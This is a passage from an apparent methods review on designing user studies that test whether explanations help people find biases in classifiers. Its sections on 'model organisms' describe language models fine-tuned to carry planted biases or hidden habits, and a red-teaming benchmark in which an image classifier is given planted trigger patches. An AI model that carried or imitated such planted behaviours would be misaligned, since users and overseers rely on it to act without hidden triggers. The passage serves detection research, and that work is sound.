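They planted the shape bias the other way round. Clear Peekies (leg position below 0.45) mostly had cubic blocks, and clear Stretchies (above 0.55) mostly had round ones. Between 0.45 and 0.55, every shape was equally common. Shape therefore correlates with the label across most of the dataset but adds no information beyond leg position, so a classifier could ignore it without losing accuracy.

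The background, the animal's position in the picture and its posture were unrelated to the type of animal, and Sixt and colleagues expected the classifier to ignore them.

Widening the ambiguous band strengthens the incentive because it makes the task harder to solve with the legs alone. Schuessler and colleagues add that the biases can depend on each other. For example, colour could predict the animal only when the animal is turned beyond a certain angle.

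### Three measures of reliance

After training, Sixt and colleagues rendered pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute and compared the classifier's outputs. These outputs are logits. A logit is the raw score that a classifier computes before converting it into a probability. With two classes, a positive logit favours one class, a negative logit favours the other, and zero means that the classifier is undecided. The conversion for a logit *f* is

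$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

so a move from 0 to 2.5 raises the probability of the first class from 50% to about 92%.

The researchers calculated three quantities for each attribute. The prediction flip is the percentage of pairs in which the change moved the logit across zero and so changed the predicted animal. The median logit change is the typical size of the shift, regardless of its direction. For the third, they fitted a straight line that predicts the change in the logit, Δ*f*, from the change in the attribute, and calculated how much of the variation the line explains:

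$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\Delta f_i - \widehat{\Delta f}_i)^2}{\sum_i (\Delta f_i - \overline{\Delta f})^2}$$

The hat marks the line's prediction for a pair, and the bar marks the average over all pairs. R² is close to 1 if making the animal redder always changes the logit in the same direction and by a proportional amount. It is close to 0 if the same change raises the logit in some pictures and lowers it in others.

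| Attribute | Planted? | Prediction flip | Median logit change | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | defines the animals | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Colour | yes | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Shape of blocks | yes | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending | no | 3.64% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Rotation to the side (yaw) | no | 3.48% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Background | no | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

Leg position influences the classifier most, as it should. Colour comes second on all three measures, so the ambiguous band did get the classifier to use colour. The classifier also used shape, which it did not need, but less consistently.

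### Deciding what counts as relevant

Before collecting any answers, Sixt and colleagues registered that they would score legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. These labels are fragile. In the lower half of the table, changing the shape flips 3.92% of predictions and changing the bend flips 3.64%, a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point, yet a participant who calls both relevant gains a point for shape and loses one for bend.

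A threshold on prediction flips would not have solved this. At 3%, bending and yaw would count as relevant along with shape. At 3.7%, only the three intended attributes would pass, but nobody would choose 3.7% without seeing the results first. With the median logit change, no threshold works, because shape has a smaller value than five of the seven attributes that were supposed to be irrelevant.

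Only R² separates the two groups, with 0.307 for shape and at most 0.007 for any irrelevant attribute. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the irrelevant attributes sometimes flip a prediction, but in a random direction. This might happen because bending or turning an animal makes its legs harder to see. The classifier would then become less confident about both Peekies and Stretchies, which would move the logit up in some pictures and down in others. Posture would therefore affect the classifier's output without being evidence for either animal.

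R² measures how consistent an effect is but not how large it is, so an attribute that moved the logit by a negligible but perfectly proportional amount would score 1. It also detects only linear effects. If a classifier favoured "Stretchy" whenever the spine was bent in either direction, bending could score 0 even though the classifier relied on it systematically. Yaw fits a straight line particularly poorly because it runs through a full circle, so its two extremes are the same view. The restriction to linear effects is unlikely to have hidden a real bias in Two4Two, because posture was unrelated to the label and using it wouldn't have helped the classifier. With photographs, researchers can't rule out accidental correlations, so it would be safer to plot the logit against the attribute as well.

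Sixt and colleagues measured bending and the three rotations separately but asked participants about posture as a single attribute, "rotation or bending". Changing all four at once would probably flip more predictions than changing any one of them, and possibly more than changing the shape. In their 50-person study, 12 of the 43 participants whose answers they kept said that posture was relevant. The researchers scored these answers as wrong, but some of the 12 may have correctly noticed that posture affected the classifier's predictions.

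A designer can avoid most of these disputes by choosing the measure and the threshold before looking at the trained model. The measure should match the wording of the question. If the question is whether a feature makes the model more likely to give one particular answer, the measure must account for direction. One option is to move the feature from one end of its range to the other in the same picture and average the signed change in the logit. Random effects then cancel out, and the average still shows how large the effect is. If the question is only whether a feature affects the output, bending does affect it, and the answer key has to say so.

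Attributes should also fall well above or below the threshold. If one falls close to it, the designer can retrain the model with a stronger or weaker correlation, or leave that attribute out of the score. After retraining, the designer should repeat the measurements, because the answer key has to describe the exact model that participants will see.

Graded scoring avoids the need for a cutoff between relevant and irrelevant features. Participants rate or rank the features, and the researcher calculates how well their order agrees with the measured one. Someone who ranks legs first, colour second and shape third then scores higher than someone who ranks shape first, although a relevant-or-irrelevant question would give them the same score. Features with values near zero should count as tied, since the difference between 0.000 and 0.006 means nothing. The choice of measure still matters, because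 ranking bending above shape is wrong according to R² but right according to the median logit change.

### The spurious score

When the planted feature can be added to a picture, researchers can use a measure that is easier to interpret. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective* introduced it for classifiers of hand radiographs, knee radiographs and dog breeds. The researchers used three signals: a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They planted each signal by adding it to every training picture of a single class. For example, they put the tag on all the hand radiographs of children in the pre-puberty group, one of five age groups the classifier had to tell apart.

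The spurious score for a signal *c* and the class *j* that it accompanies is

$$SC_{c,j} = P\big[\,\text{label}(x + c) = j \;\big|\; \text{label}(x) \neq j\,\big]$$

where *x* is a picture without the signal, *x + c* is the same picture with the signal added, and "label" is the classifier's answer. The score is the probability that adding the signal changes the answer to *j*, among pictures that had a different answer before.

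Suppose a researcher has 1,000 radiographs without tags, and the classifier assigns 800 of them to groups other than pre-puberty. The researcher pastes the tag onto these 800. If the classifier now labels 720 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 720/800 = 0.9. The other 200 are excluded because the classifier had already labeled them pre-puberty without the tag.

A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. A classifier that changed its prediction for 400 of the 800 radiographs would score 0.5 and belong to neither group. The gap between the thresholds kept doubtful cases out of the study, which the Two4Two labels did not do. The researchers also trained five models of each kind from different random starting points, so their results did not depend on a single training run.

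The score counts only switches towards one class, so it largely ignores the undirected flips that made bending look relevant. The normal models, which never saw tags in training, serve as a control. If a tag changed a classifier's answer just by covering part of the hand, it would do the same to a normal model. A score below 0.1 for the normal model rules out this explanation.

High cut-offs make researchers surer which models are biased, but they select for extreme biases. In a model that scores 0.9, the tag outweighs nearly everything else in the picture. Two4Two's colour bias flips only 7% of predictions. The two measures are not equivalent, but a model with a bias that weak might well have been classed as normal under a high cut-off.

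### Making the bias hard enough to find

A bias can be hard for people to notice even when the model relies on it strongly. In the same paper's user study, participants who were not warned about the signals did not reliably reject the biased classifiers. A designer therefore has to set both how strongly the model relies on a feature and how visible that feature is to people.

Schuessler and colleagues' 30-person pilot suggests how much an explanation could help. After studying 150 sorted pictures, only 43% of participants recognised the colour bias, compared with 83% for leg position. Most participants correctly rejected the two patterns that the researchers considered irrelevant (90% and 83%), so they were not simply agreeing with every statement.

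An explanation could raise detection of the colour bias by at most 57 percentage points, and detection of the leg position bias by at most 17. These estimates are rough. In the sample, 13 of 30 people found the colour bias, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. Schuessler and colleagues also did not report how much changing the colour or the rotation altered the classifier's output. They inferred from the design that the biases affected it, so their answer key is less certain than the later one.

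Before their main comparison of explanations, Sixt and colleagues ran a second check, this time with 50 people and a measured answer key. They wanted to confirm that at least one planted bias was harder to find than leg position. Leg position (identified by 86%) was significantly easier to find than colour (49%), but not significantly easier than shape.

Participants could answer only "relevant" or "irrelevant", so random guessing would also produce about 49%. But only 14% wrongly called the background relevant, and 28% the posture, which suggests that participants did better than guessing. If these figures show how often people say "relevant" without good reason, then some of the 49% had noticed the colour. A more direct test would be to show another group a classifier trained without the colour bias and count how many still call colour relevant.

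Colour is a better target than shape because it clearly belongs in the answer key and more people miss it. If a pilot shows that a bias is too easy to find, the designer should make it less visible, for instance by spreading the feature more evenly across the clear-cut cases. Weakening the model's reliance on the feature would also make the bias harder to find, but the study would then lack a clear right answer.

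### Planting biases in language models

Researchers now plant biases in language models too, mostly to test whether software tools can find them. They call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted three demographic biases in a version of Llama 3.1 that answers multiple-choice medical questions. One model favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third favoured low doses for Asian patients.

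To check each bias, Wang and colleagues measured how often the model chose the biased answer when the question mentioned the patient's characteristic, and how often it did so when the characteristic was removed. Both rates are necessary because a model that recommends a low dose for 75% of Asian patients seems biased, but if it does the same for 73% of patients whose ethnicity isn't given, it simply recommends low doses to most patients. The researchers set a threshold for each rate and discarded the models that missed either one. They also found it useful to include questions without the characteristic in the training data, paired with the original answers, so that the model learned when not to apply the bias.

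Planting a bias can damage the rest of the model. Training on target answers reduced the models' medical accuracy considerably more than training on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Other researchers trained a separate set of models to answer only "yes" or "no" about buying a car, and those models gave no reason when asked for one. People who saw a model damaged in these ways might notice the damage and never find the bias, or might be unable to question the model as they would a real one.

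Wang and colleagues' remedy was to move the trained model part of the way back towards the original:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{biased}}$$

*W* stands for the model's weights and *q* for the share of the training that remains. In one model, the age bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, and it fell below the threshold only at *q* = 0.6. As *q* fell, medical accuracy and the style of the model's written reasoning moved back towards those of the original model.

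The planting method also affects how easy a behaviour is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to show one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the habit appeared about equally often with each. They then used software to look for the habits in the models' internal activations. One tool succeeded on average 41% of the time with models trained directly on the habit, but 16% with models that had learned it from another model's outputs. Models were also among the hardest to interpret when the researchers had worked the habit into their original training data.

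Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training makes habits easy to find partly because the training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the model. If they are right, an explanation method could do well in a user study by exposing those traces, but do worse on a bias acquired through ordinary training. The evidence comes from small models and automated investigators, so people may not be affected to the same degree. A designer can test whether the result depends on how the bias was planted by planting the same bias in two ways.

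### How natural biases differ

These experiments compare planted behaviours with each other. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is a better source on biases that nobody planted. It examines seven language models making decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. The researchers used software to write two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, and compared how often the model accepted each version. They count any systematic shift in decisions as a bias, whether or not it is unfair.

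The biases Arcuschin and colleagues report changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In a set of 50 applications, a shift of 3 points would alter one or two decisions, and a participant could not tell which. Wang and colleagues' age-biased model gave the planted answer to 72% of the questions about young patients. The true contrast is probably a little smaller, because Arcuschin and colleagues kept only biases that the models rarely mentioned in their written reasoning, and so left out any stronger ones that the models stated openly. They also cite earlier work on the same job applications that found shifts of 6 to 12 points when the models did not reason in writing first.

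Natural biases are also more numerous, and they overlap. Several of the models favoured women as well as applicants from ethnic minorities, and some loan decisions also depended on how formal the application sounded. The software varied gender in several ways, sometimes changing the pronouns, sometimes changing the first name and sometimes adding words like "male" to a job title. Claude Sonnet 4's measured advantage for women in hiring ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points depending on which change the software made, and a single answer key for "gender" would hide that variation.

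Some natural biases are hard to name. One model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job advertisement did not ask for it. A follow-up test suggested that the preference involved ethnicity or culture as well as knowledge of another language. If a participant had written "it prefers people who speak several languages", it would be hard to judge whether that was right. In Two4Two, by contrast, the researchers know that the bias is "colour" because colour is a setting in their software.

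It is also hard to change only one thing in a text. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to check whether the edited applications differed in any unintended way, and the check removed 42% of the candidate biases. The problem is worse for natural biases than for planted ones, because the researcher doesn't know in advance which differences matter.

Participants who fail to find a strong, single, easily named bias would probably also miss a natural one. Success is harder to generalise from, but a designer can learn more from it by planting the same bias at several strengths. The designer trains several models on data in which the feature agrees with the label in, say, 60%, 75% and 90% of examples, measures how much each model relies on the feature, and gives each model to a different group. This takes more participants, but it can show how strong a bias has to be before people notice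 it, and whether an explanation helps them notice weaker ones.

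## Asking about hypotheses chosen in advance

Once researchers have measured what a model relies on, they have to decide how to ask participants about it. The simplest way is to write statements about the model in advance and have participants judge them. For a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow, the question could take any of these forms:

- "Is the background relevant or irrelevant to the classifier's answer?" Participants answer this for every feature on a list.
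- "The classifier is more likely to answer 'wolf' when there is snow in the picture. How plausible is this, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very)?"
- "Which of these affects the classifier's answer most: ear shape, fur colour, pose, collar, snow, trees, people or image sharpness?"

Sixt and colleagues asked their Two4Two participants whether each attribute was relevant or irrelevant, while participants in Schuessler and colleagues' pilot rated statements. The format limits what people can express. Someone who suspects both the snow and the trees can mark both as relevant, but has to drop one when choosing a single answer from a list. Ratings let people express doubt, but they have no fixed chance level, and some people rate everything highly, so the analysis has to correct for that.

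A computer can score all of these answers, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues needed three evaluators to decide which of their students had mentioned the snow. The answers are also easier to compare, because everyone judges the same features. A student who didn't mention the background in free text may have considered and rejected it, or may never have thought of it. Closed questions are also less work for participants, who only have to click an answer.

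If the list includes features the model doesn't use, closed questions measure false alarms directly. In the husky-and-wolf study, a student who named the snow along with five wrong guesses counted as correct. If the student had instead marked each of those features as relevant on a list, the result would have been one hit and five false alarms.

The main defect is that participants can learn from the list what to look for. Someone who has never thought about the background may read the question, go back to the pictures and notice the snow. The study would record a hit, but in real use nobody would have asked her, so she would have missed the bias. A closed question therefore tests whether people recognise a bias when someone else names it, not whether they would have thought of it themselves. A list of eight features reveals less than a single question about snow, but it still includes the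 right answer.

### What a warning changes

The most direct evidence on this problem comes from the user study in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to two groups and warned only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 to 5 as in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study, and gave a reason.

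Some participants saw saliency maps from SmoothGrad. Others saw the results of TCAV, a concept-based method that measures how sensitive a class is to a concept supplied by the user, or of influence functions, which rank the training pictures by their effect on the model's error for a given picture. A control condition showed only the classifier's predictions. The biased classifiers had all passed the spurious-score threshold. The median ratings were:

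| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants did not clearly reject the biased classifier with any of the methods unless they were warned, and even then they rejected it only when they had TCAV.

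The explanations did have some effect on people who had not been warned. These participants gave the biased classifier a median rating of 3 with each explanation method, compared with 4 in the control condition, and the paper reports these differences as statistically significant. With influence functions, however, participants also gave the normal classifier a 3, so they may simply have been lukewarm about both.

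The TCAV result is weaker than it looks. The normal classifier scored one point higher than the biased one whether or not participants had received a warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, so it may have made people more suspicious in general without helping them tell the two classifiers apart. The control ratings also call for caution, because participants who received a warning but no explanation rated the biased classifier a point higher than the normal one, for no obvious reason. A median on a five-point scale can move by a point when a few people change their answers.

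TCAV also resembles a closed question, because it can score only the concepts that someone has chosen. If its chart includes a bar for "hospital tag", the label names the bias for the reader.

The study's outcome was a deployment rating, so it can't show how many people identified the signal. It tests how a warning affects people's willingness to reject a model, which is only indirect evidence of how much a list of features would help them name a bias. To measure that directly, a designer could show two groups the same explanations, give one group a list of features and the other an empty text box, and compare how many people in each group identify the planted feature.

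Knowing about a signal also helps people decide what to inspect. A saliency map can highlight a hospital tag only in a picture that contains one, and the paper advises practitioners to compute the map for the class that the tag accompanies. An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at the right pictures. In a user study, the researchers choose the pictures. If most of the pictures contain the planted feature, the researchers have already done part of the search for the participants, however they phrase the question.

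### Planted triggers and eight options

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used multiple-choice questions on a larger scale. They planted 12 biases in a ResNet-50 classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. Each bias linked a trigger to an unrelated label. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley pasted onto a picture, which usually made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Another four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as the look of a jaguar's coat. The last four were ordinary objects that already appeared in some photographs, such as a fork, which the classifier learned to associate with "cicada".

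The explanations came from feature-synthesis tools, which construct images that push the classifier towards a chosen label. If the classifier has learned to label images of forks as "cicada", the images constructed for "cicada" should contain something that looks like a fork. Unlike with a saliency map, the user doesn't need any pictures that contain the trigger.

For each trigger, participants saw ten of these images and chose which of eight options the images resembled. The researchers ran ten surveys, one for each of nine tools and one that combined the images from all nine. 100 people took each survey and nobody could take more than one, so 1,000 people took part.

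Participants using any single tool chose the right trigger no more than half of the time. Four tools gave the best results. Two of them use an image generator to produce patches that fool the classifier. The third, SNAFUE, looks for natural pictures similar to such patches, and the fourth, a form of feature visualisation, creates an image that strongly activates the output for the chosen label. TABOR, a tool for reconstructing planted triggers, did badly, as did two other forms of feature visualisation. The combined survey had the highest score, but not by a significant margin.

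None of the tools helped people find the style triggers, although the classifier relied on them heavily. Applying a style to new pictures produced the planted label 82% to 100% of the time. The rate for the ordinary objects was only 31% to 43%, yet people did find some of them.

Participants only had to say what the images looked like, so they didn't need to think about the classifier. The researchers, not the participants, concluded from "these look like forks" that the classifier associates forks with cicadas. The survey is a good test of whether the images are recognisable, but it doesn't show that participants could have drawn this conclusion themselves.

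Casper and colleagues also had a model, CLIP, answer the questions. CLIP represents images and text in a common numerical form, so it can calculate how well each option matches an image. People scored higher and were more consistent, but the two scores measure different things. The human score is the share of people who chose the right option, while the CLIP score is the average confidence that CLIP assigned to it. If CLIP had assigned its highest confidence to the right option every time, but that confidence was only 40%, its score would have been 40% instead of 100%. CLIP also dates from 2021, so the result is not evidence that people would outperform a newer model.

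*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) invited other researchers to beat the benchmark's best score of 49%. Jieun Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of one of the patch generators. The organisers report that, across the benchmark and the competition, several methods helped people find all of the patches and objects, but the styles remained difficult.

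The competition also had a task without a list. The classifier contained four more object triggers that the organisers had kept secret, and teams could use any means to identify them. Five teams made 20 guesses and got 15 right, and two teams identified all four triggers. The teams were specialists using their own tools, so their success rate isn't comparable with the survey participants'.

Their mistakes are more useful, because they show the kind of error a list can hide. A potted plant made the classifier answer "punching bag", and one team guessed that the trigger was "boxing gloves". A carrot made it answer "drum", and the same team guessed "barrel". The team had probably found features of punching bags and drums instead of the triggers. If the team had chosen from a list that included the potted plant but not boxing gloves, it couldn't have made the first mistake and might have chosen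 the right answer by elimination.

### How many correct answers are better than guessing

A participant who guesses at random among eight options will be right 12.5% of the time. With 100 participants, the standard error of this rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.125 \times 0.875}{100}} \approx 0.033$$

The usual threshold is 1.96 standard errors above chance, or about 19%. An exact calculation gives a similar threshold. If all 100 people guess, there is a 4% probability that at least 19 of them will be right and a 7% probability that at least 18 will.

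This threshold suits a single question, but the 2023 benchmark had 12 triggers and ten surveys, giving 120 scores. If everyone had guessed, about five of these scores would have reached 19%. The threshold would have to be 26% to keep the risk of any such false success below 5%.

An average over all triggers also depends heavily on which ones the researchers include. If participants were at chance on the four styles, an overall score of 49% would mean they were right about 67% of the time on the patches and objects. A benchmark with eight styles and four objects would have made the same tool look much worse.

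These calculations assume that people who guess pick each option equally often. They may prefer some options, and the designer has to allow for this when writing the list.

### Writing the wrong options

Casper and colleagues wanted their questions to be moderately difficult, so they chose wrong options that were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. Suppose the images for the fork trigger show only that something is made of metal. If the fork is the only metal object on the list, everyone who notices the metal will get the answer right. If four of the eight objects are metal, a quarter of these people will be right, and if all eight are, only 12.5% will be, which is no better than guessing. The explanation is equally poor in each case but the scores differ widely, so scores from different lists are not comparable.

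A multiple-choice question can make a useless explanation look successful. TABOR's images were essentially noise, but Casper and colleagues suspect that for some of the styles the noise looked more like the right option than like the other options. Participants had to choose an option, so they chose the nearest match.

The wrong options should be as plausible as the right one to people who haven't seen the explanation. A designer can check this by showing a pilot group the question with uninformative images, such as those the same tool produces for a classifier without the trigger. If 30% of the pilot group choose "fork", the baseline for that question is 30% instead of 12.5%. If nobody chooses one of the wrong options, the designer should replace it, because it isn't making the question harder.

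When the question is about features of the classifier's input, the options should also be equally visible. If snow fills half of a photograph and a collar takes up a few pixels, a participant with no idea how the classifier works may choose the snow because it stands out. A better list would offer snow alongside other large features, such as trees or the animal's fur.

Some options have to be features that the model ignores, and the researchers should measure this the same way they measured the planted bias. Otherwise they may count a correct observation as a false alarm, as could have happened with posture in Two4Two. The options also must not overlap. If the list contains both "snow" and "background", a participant who chooses "background" has noticed the bias but will be marked wrong.

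A "none of these" option lets people who see nothing in the explanation say so instead of guessing. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) offered such an option when they compared two tools that explain a classifier by generating images. The 100 participants compared each generated image with the part of a real photograph that the classifier had focused on. They could say the two were similar in shape, colour, context or several other respects, or choose "none". The researchers' own tool, also called DEXTER, received fewer "none" answers than the older one.

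"None of these" should sometimes be the right answer, for instance when the question is about a label with no planted trigger. Otherwise, participants may learn to ignore it. Cautious people will choose it more readily than confident ones, so researchers should report how often each group used it along with the share of correct answers.

### Rating a report or rating the model

Two studies from 2025 asked people to rate bias from 1 to 5, but only one tested what participants believed about a model.

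In another part of their study, Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER's written reports. The tool generates images that a classifier assigns to a given class, and a language model describes them and summarises any bias it finds. The researchers trained two classifiers to distinguish faces of people aged 20 to 29 from those of people aged 50 to 59. They trained one on balanced data and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one.

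Participants read a report on each age group for both classifiers. They learned from the question whether the training data had been biased, and rated whether the report accurately identified the presence or absence of gender bias. The average ratings were 4.20 and 4.10 for the biased classifier, and 3.89 and 3.88 for the balanced one.

These participants already knew the answer, so they did not have to work out anything about the classifier. They only judged whether the text agreed with that answer, which the researchers could have done by reading the reports. The wording also equates the composition of the training data with what the classifier learned, but a classifier may ignore a correlation in its data.

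Someone who didn't know the answer might have understood the reports differently. The report on older faces for the balanced classifier calls the class "not inherently biased", but warns that an emphasis on serious expressions could reinforce stereotypes about age. A reader could easily conclude that this classifier was biased too. A better test would withhold the information about the training data and ask whether being male makes the classifier more likely to answer "20 to 29", less likely, or neither.

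In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), six annotators read online comments that mentioned race and said whether they found each one toxic. They then saw explanations that scored how important each word was to a language model's verdict on the same comment. For each explanation, they rated how much the verdict seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes, a question they could get wrong. The study used 48 comments and six explanation methods.

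The researchers compared these ratings with a measured unfairness score. For a comment *x*, they replaced the words that refer to one racial group with words for the other to obtain *x′*, and calculated

$$IU(x) = \left| f(x) - f(x') \right|$$

where *f* is the probability that the model assigns to its original verdict. If the model is 90% sure that a comment about Black people is toxic, but only 60% sure when the comment is about white people, the score is 0.30. Good explanations should lead annotators to give high ratings to verdicts with high scores and low ratings to the others, so the correlation between the two counts both missed biases and false alarms against an explanation.

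The correlation was highest, at 0.43, for a version of occlusion that showed the size of each word's effect but not its direction. Occlusion removes each word in turn and records how much the output changes. When it also showed the direction, the correlation was 0.34. The correlation was only 0.12 for the method that annotators found easiest to interpret, and −0.08 for the least successful one. With only 48 comments, the true correlation behind the 0.43 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the difference between the two versions of occlusion may be due to chance.

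The statement "this verdict relies on racial bias" is a hypothesis about the model, and the researchers had a measurement to check it against. The hate-speech study is therefore the kind of test a designer needs, though it is much smaller than the DEXTER study. It has two weaknesses. All of the annotators saw explanations, so the study can't show how well they would have done with only the comments and verdicts. The question also named race, so the annotators didn't have to think of it themselves, and an annotator who suspected that a verdict depended on swear words had no rating for reporting that.

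## Letting participants write their own hypotheses

An open question, such as "How do you think the program decides?", lets participants report any suspicion, including one the researchers never thought of. Their answers also show whether the planted bias occurs to them.

Open-ended answers sometimes contain correct findings that nobody expected. In *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025), four experts in AI, media ethics and digital humanism examined an image generator with a tool called ViBEx, then listed everything they considered a bias. The researchers noted which of these biases an automatic method already covered. For the gender scenario, they also ran their own analysis, which confirmed some of the experts' findings.

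When participants write their own hypotheses, some answers are too vague to check, all of them take work to score, and each participant gives fewer answers in the same time than if the study supplied the hypotheses.

### Noticing a discriminatory model

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether people notice blatant discrimination without being told about it. They built a model that predicted that every Black male law graduate would fail the bar exam and every other graduate would pass. Because most candidates in the data had passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that predicts everyone will pass (94.8%).

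Participants recruited online reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. The baseline group of 28 people saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group of 27 also saw accuracy statistics. A third group of 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. The added information was accurate but useless for judging whether the model was fair. For example, the profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail. "Trust junk" is a term for material like this, which increases trust without any meaningful connection to how the model works.

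In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 participants (43%) wrote that they had noticed a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in each of the other groups, although the paper reports no significance test for this difference. Nobody fully identified the information behind the predictions, and only three people, one per group, partly identified it. Two of those three named race and family income. The researchers also counted 19 instances of participants explicitly calling the model fair.

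In the baseline group, 12 people sensed that something was wrong, but only one could say even partly what the model used. A designer has to decide in advance whether sensing a problem counts as finding the bias, or whether participants must also say what the model used. Participants may also have been unable to work out the full answer, because several rules can fit the same eight predictions.

Correll and colleagues also collected ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, the baseline group gave the model an average of 3.9 for fairness across race, and the other two groups gave it 4.8. This difference was significant, but the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics. An average of 3.9 is close to the middle of the scale, so the rating alone would not have shown that many participants had specific objections.

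Participants had some prompting to notice the bias, because the open questions asked about the model's performance and fairness. A stricter test would first ask only how the model makes decisions. Rating questions that mention race or gender should come after the open ones.

Participants may miss a bias even when asked about it directly. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments in which 769 people judged a system for recognising facial expressions. In one, most of the happy faces in the training pictures were white and most of the sad faces were Black. The researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, and most participants noticed no bias. Black participants were more likely to notice it, especially when the unhappy faces were Black. The abstract of the published paper, *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*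 (2025), adds that people judged bias from the system's performance rather than from its training data. Participants who see only the training data may therefore miss a bias they would have noticed from the model's mistakes.

### Fifteen students and 180 hypotheses

Correll and colleagues could check every answer against a rule they had written themselves. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) had no such rule because it studied the natural errors of an object detector, a model that reports whether objects such as skis or giraffes appear in a photograph. The study tested whether slice discovery algorithms help people work out where a model fails. These algorithms search a set of images for groups of similar images with a high error rate, such as stop signs in snow. A person then has to look at each group and say what its images have in common.

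Knowing where a model fails can provide a clue to which features it relies on, but doesn't identify them. The researchers' tutorial included the example of a detector that recognised 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them. Someone who noticed this might suspect that the detector relies on the people.

The researchers ran two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each algorithm produced four groups per object, for a total of 40. For the baseline, the researchers assembled another 20 groups by randomly picking photographs in which the detector had missed the object.

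The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, four from each algorithm and four from the baseline, without knowing which was which. Three students saw each group. For each group, a student looked at 20 photographs with the detector's errors framed in red and described one kind of picture on which the detector underperforms. The student then clicked on the photographs that matched the description and rated how hard the group had been to describe. The students took 30 to 55 minutes each and produced 180 hypotheses in total. The hypotheses are not independent, because a student who is good at the task will tend to do well on all 12 groups.

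Johnson and colleagues tested five predictions:

- **Correctness.** They expected more correct hypotheses with the algorithms than with random errors. Among the 136 hypotheses they could check, 73% were correct with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was significant (p < 0.001).
- **Difficulty.** Students found the groups from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors (p < 0.0001 for each).
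- **Matching images.** On average, the description matched 12.9 of the 20 photographs with Domino, 12.8 with PlaneSpot and 8.8 with random errors. Both algorithms differed significantly from the baseline.
- **Matching and correctness.** The researchers predicted that the number of matching photographs would not indicate whether a hypothesis was correct, and they found no significant relationship. The rank correlation was 0.06 with correctness and 0.08 with the size of the drop in accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.
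- **Consistency.** They expected people to write different hypotheses about the same group. All three students agreed on only 25% of the algorithms' 40 groups. On 30% of the groups, all three wrote something different.

The fourth result matters most for choosing an outcome measure. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all checked hypotheses from the two algorithms. Earlier researchers had often treated a group as useful if people could find a description that fitted most of its images. This analysis included fewer than 90 hypotheses, so a weak relationship between fit and correctness is still possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

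Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a detector finds the broccoli on most pizzas but misses it on 20 of them. An algorithm may collect those 20 pictures, and everyone who sees them will write "broccoli on pizza". The description fits all 20 pictures, but the detector may do no worse on pizzas in general than on other pictures.

PlaneSpot also shows the risk of measuring only how easy an explanation is to use. Students found its groups as easy to describe as Domino's, and their descriptions matched nearly the same number of photographs for both methods. Yet PlaneSpot's groups did not lead to significantly more correct hypotheses than random errors did.

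The students disagreed, so one person's interpretation can't establish what a group of images conveys. Many developers of these algorithms have looked at the images and written down a single hypothesis, which may be only one of several that people would form.

### Checking a written hypothesis

To find out whether a hypothesis was correct, Johnson and colleagues had to turn a sentence into a measurement. They did this in four steps:

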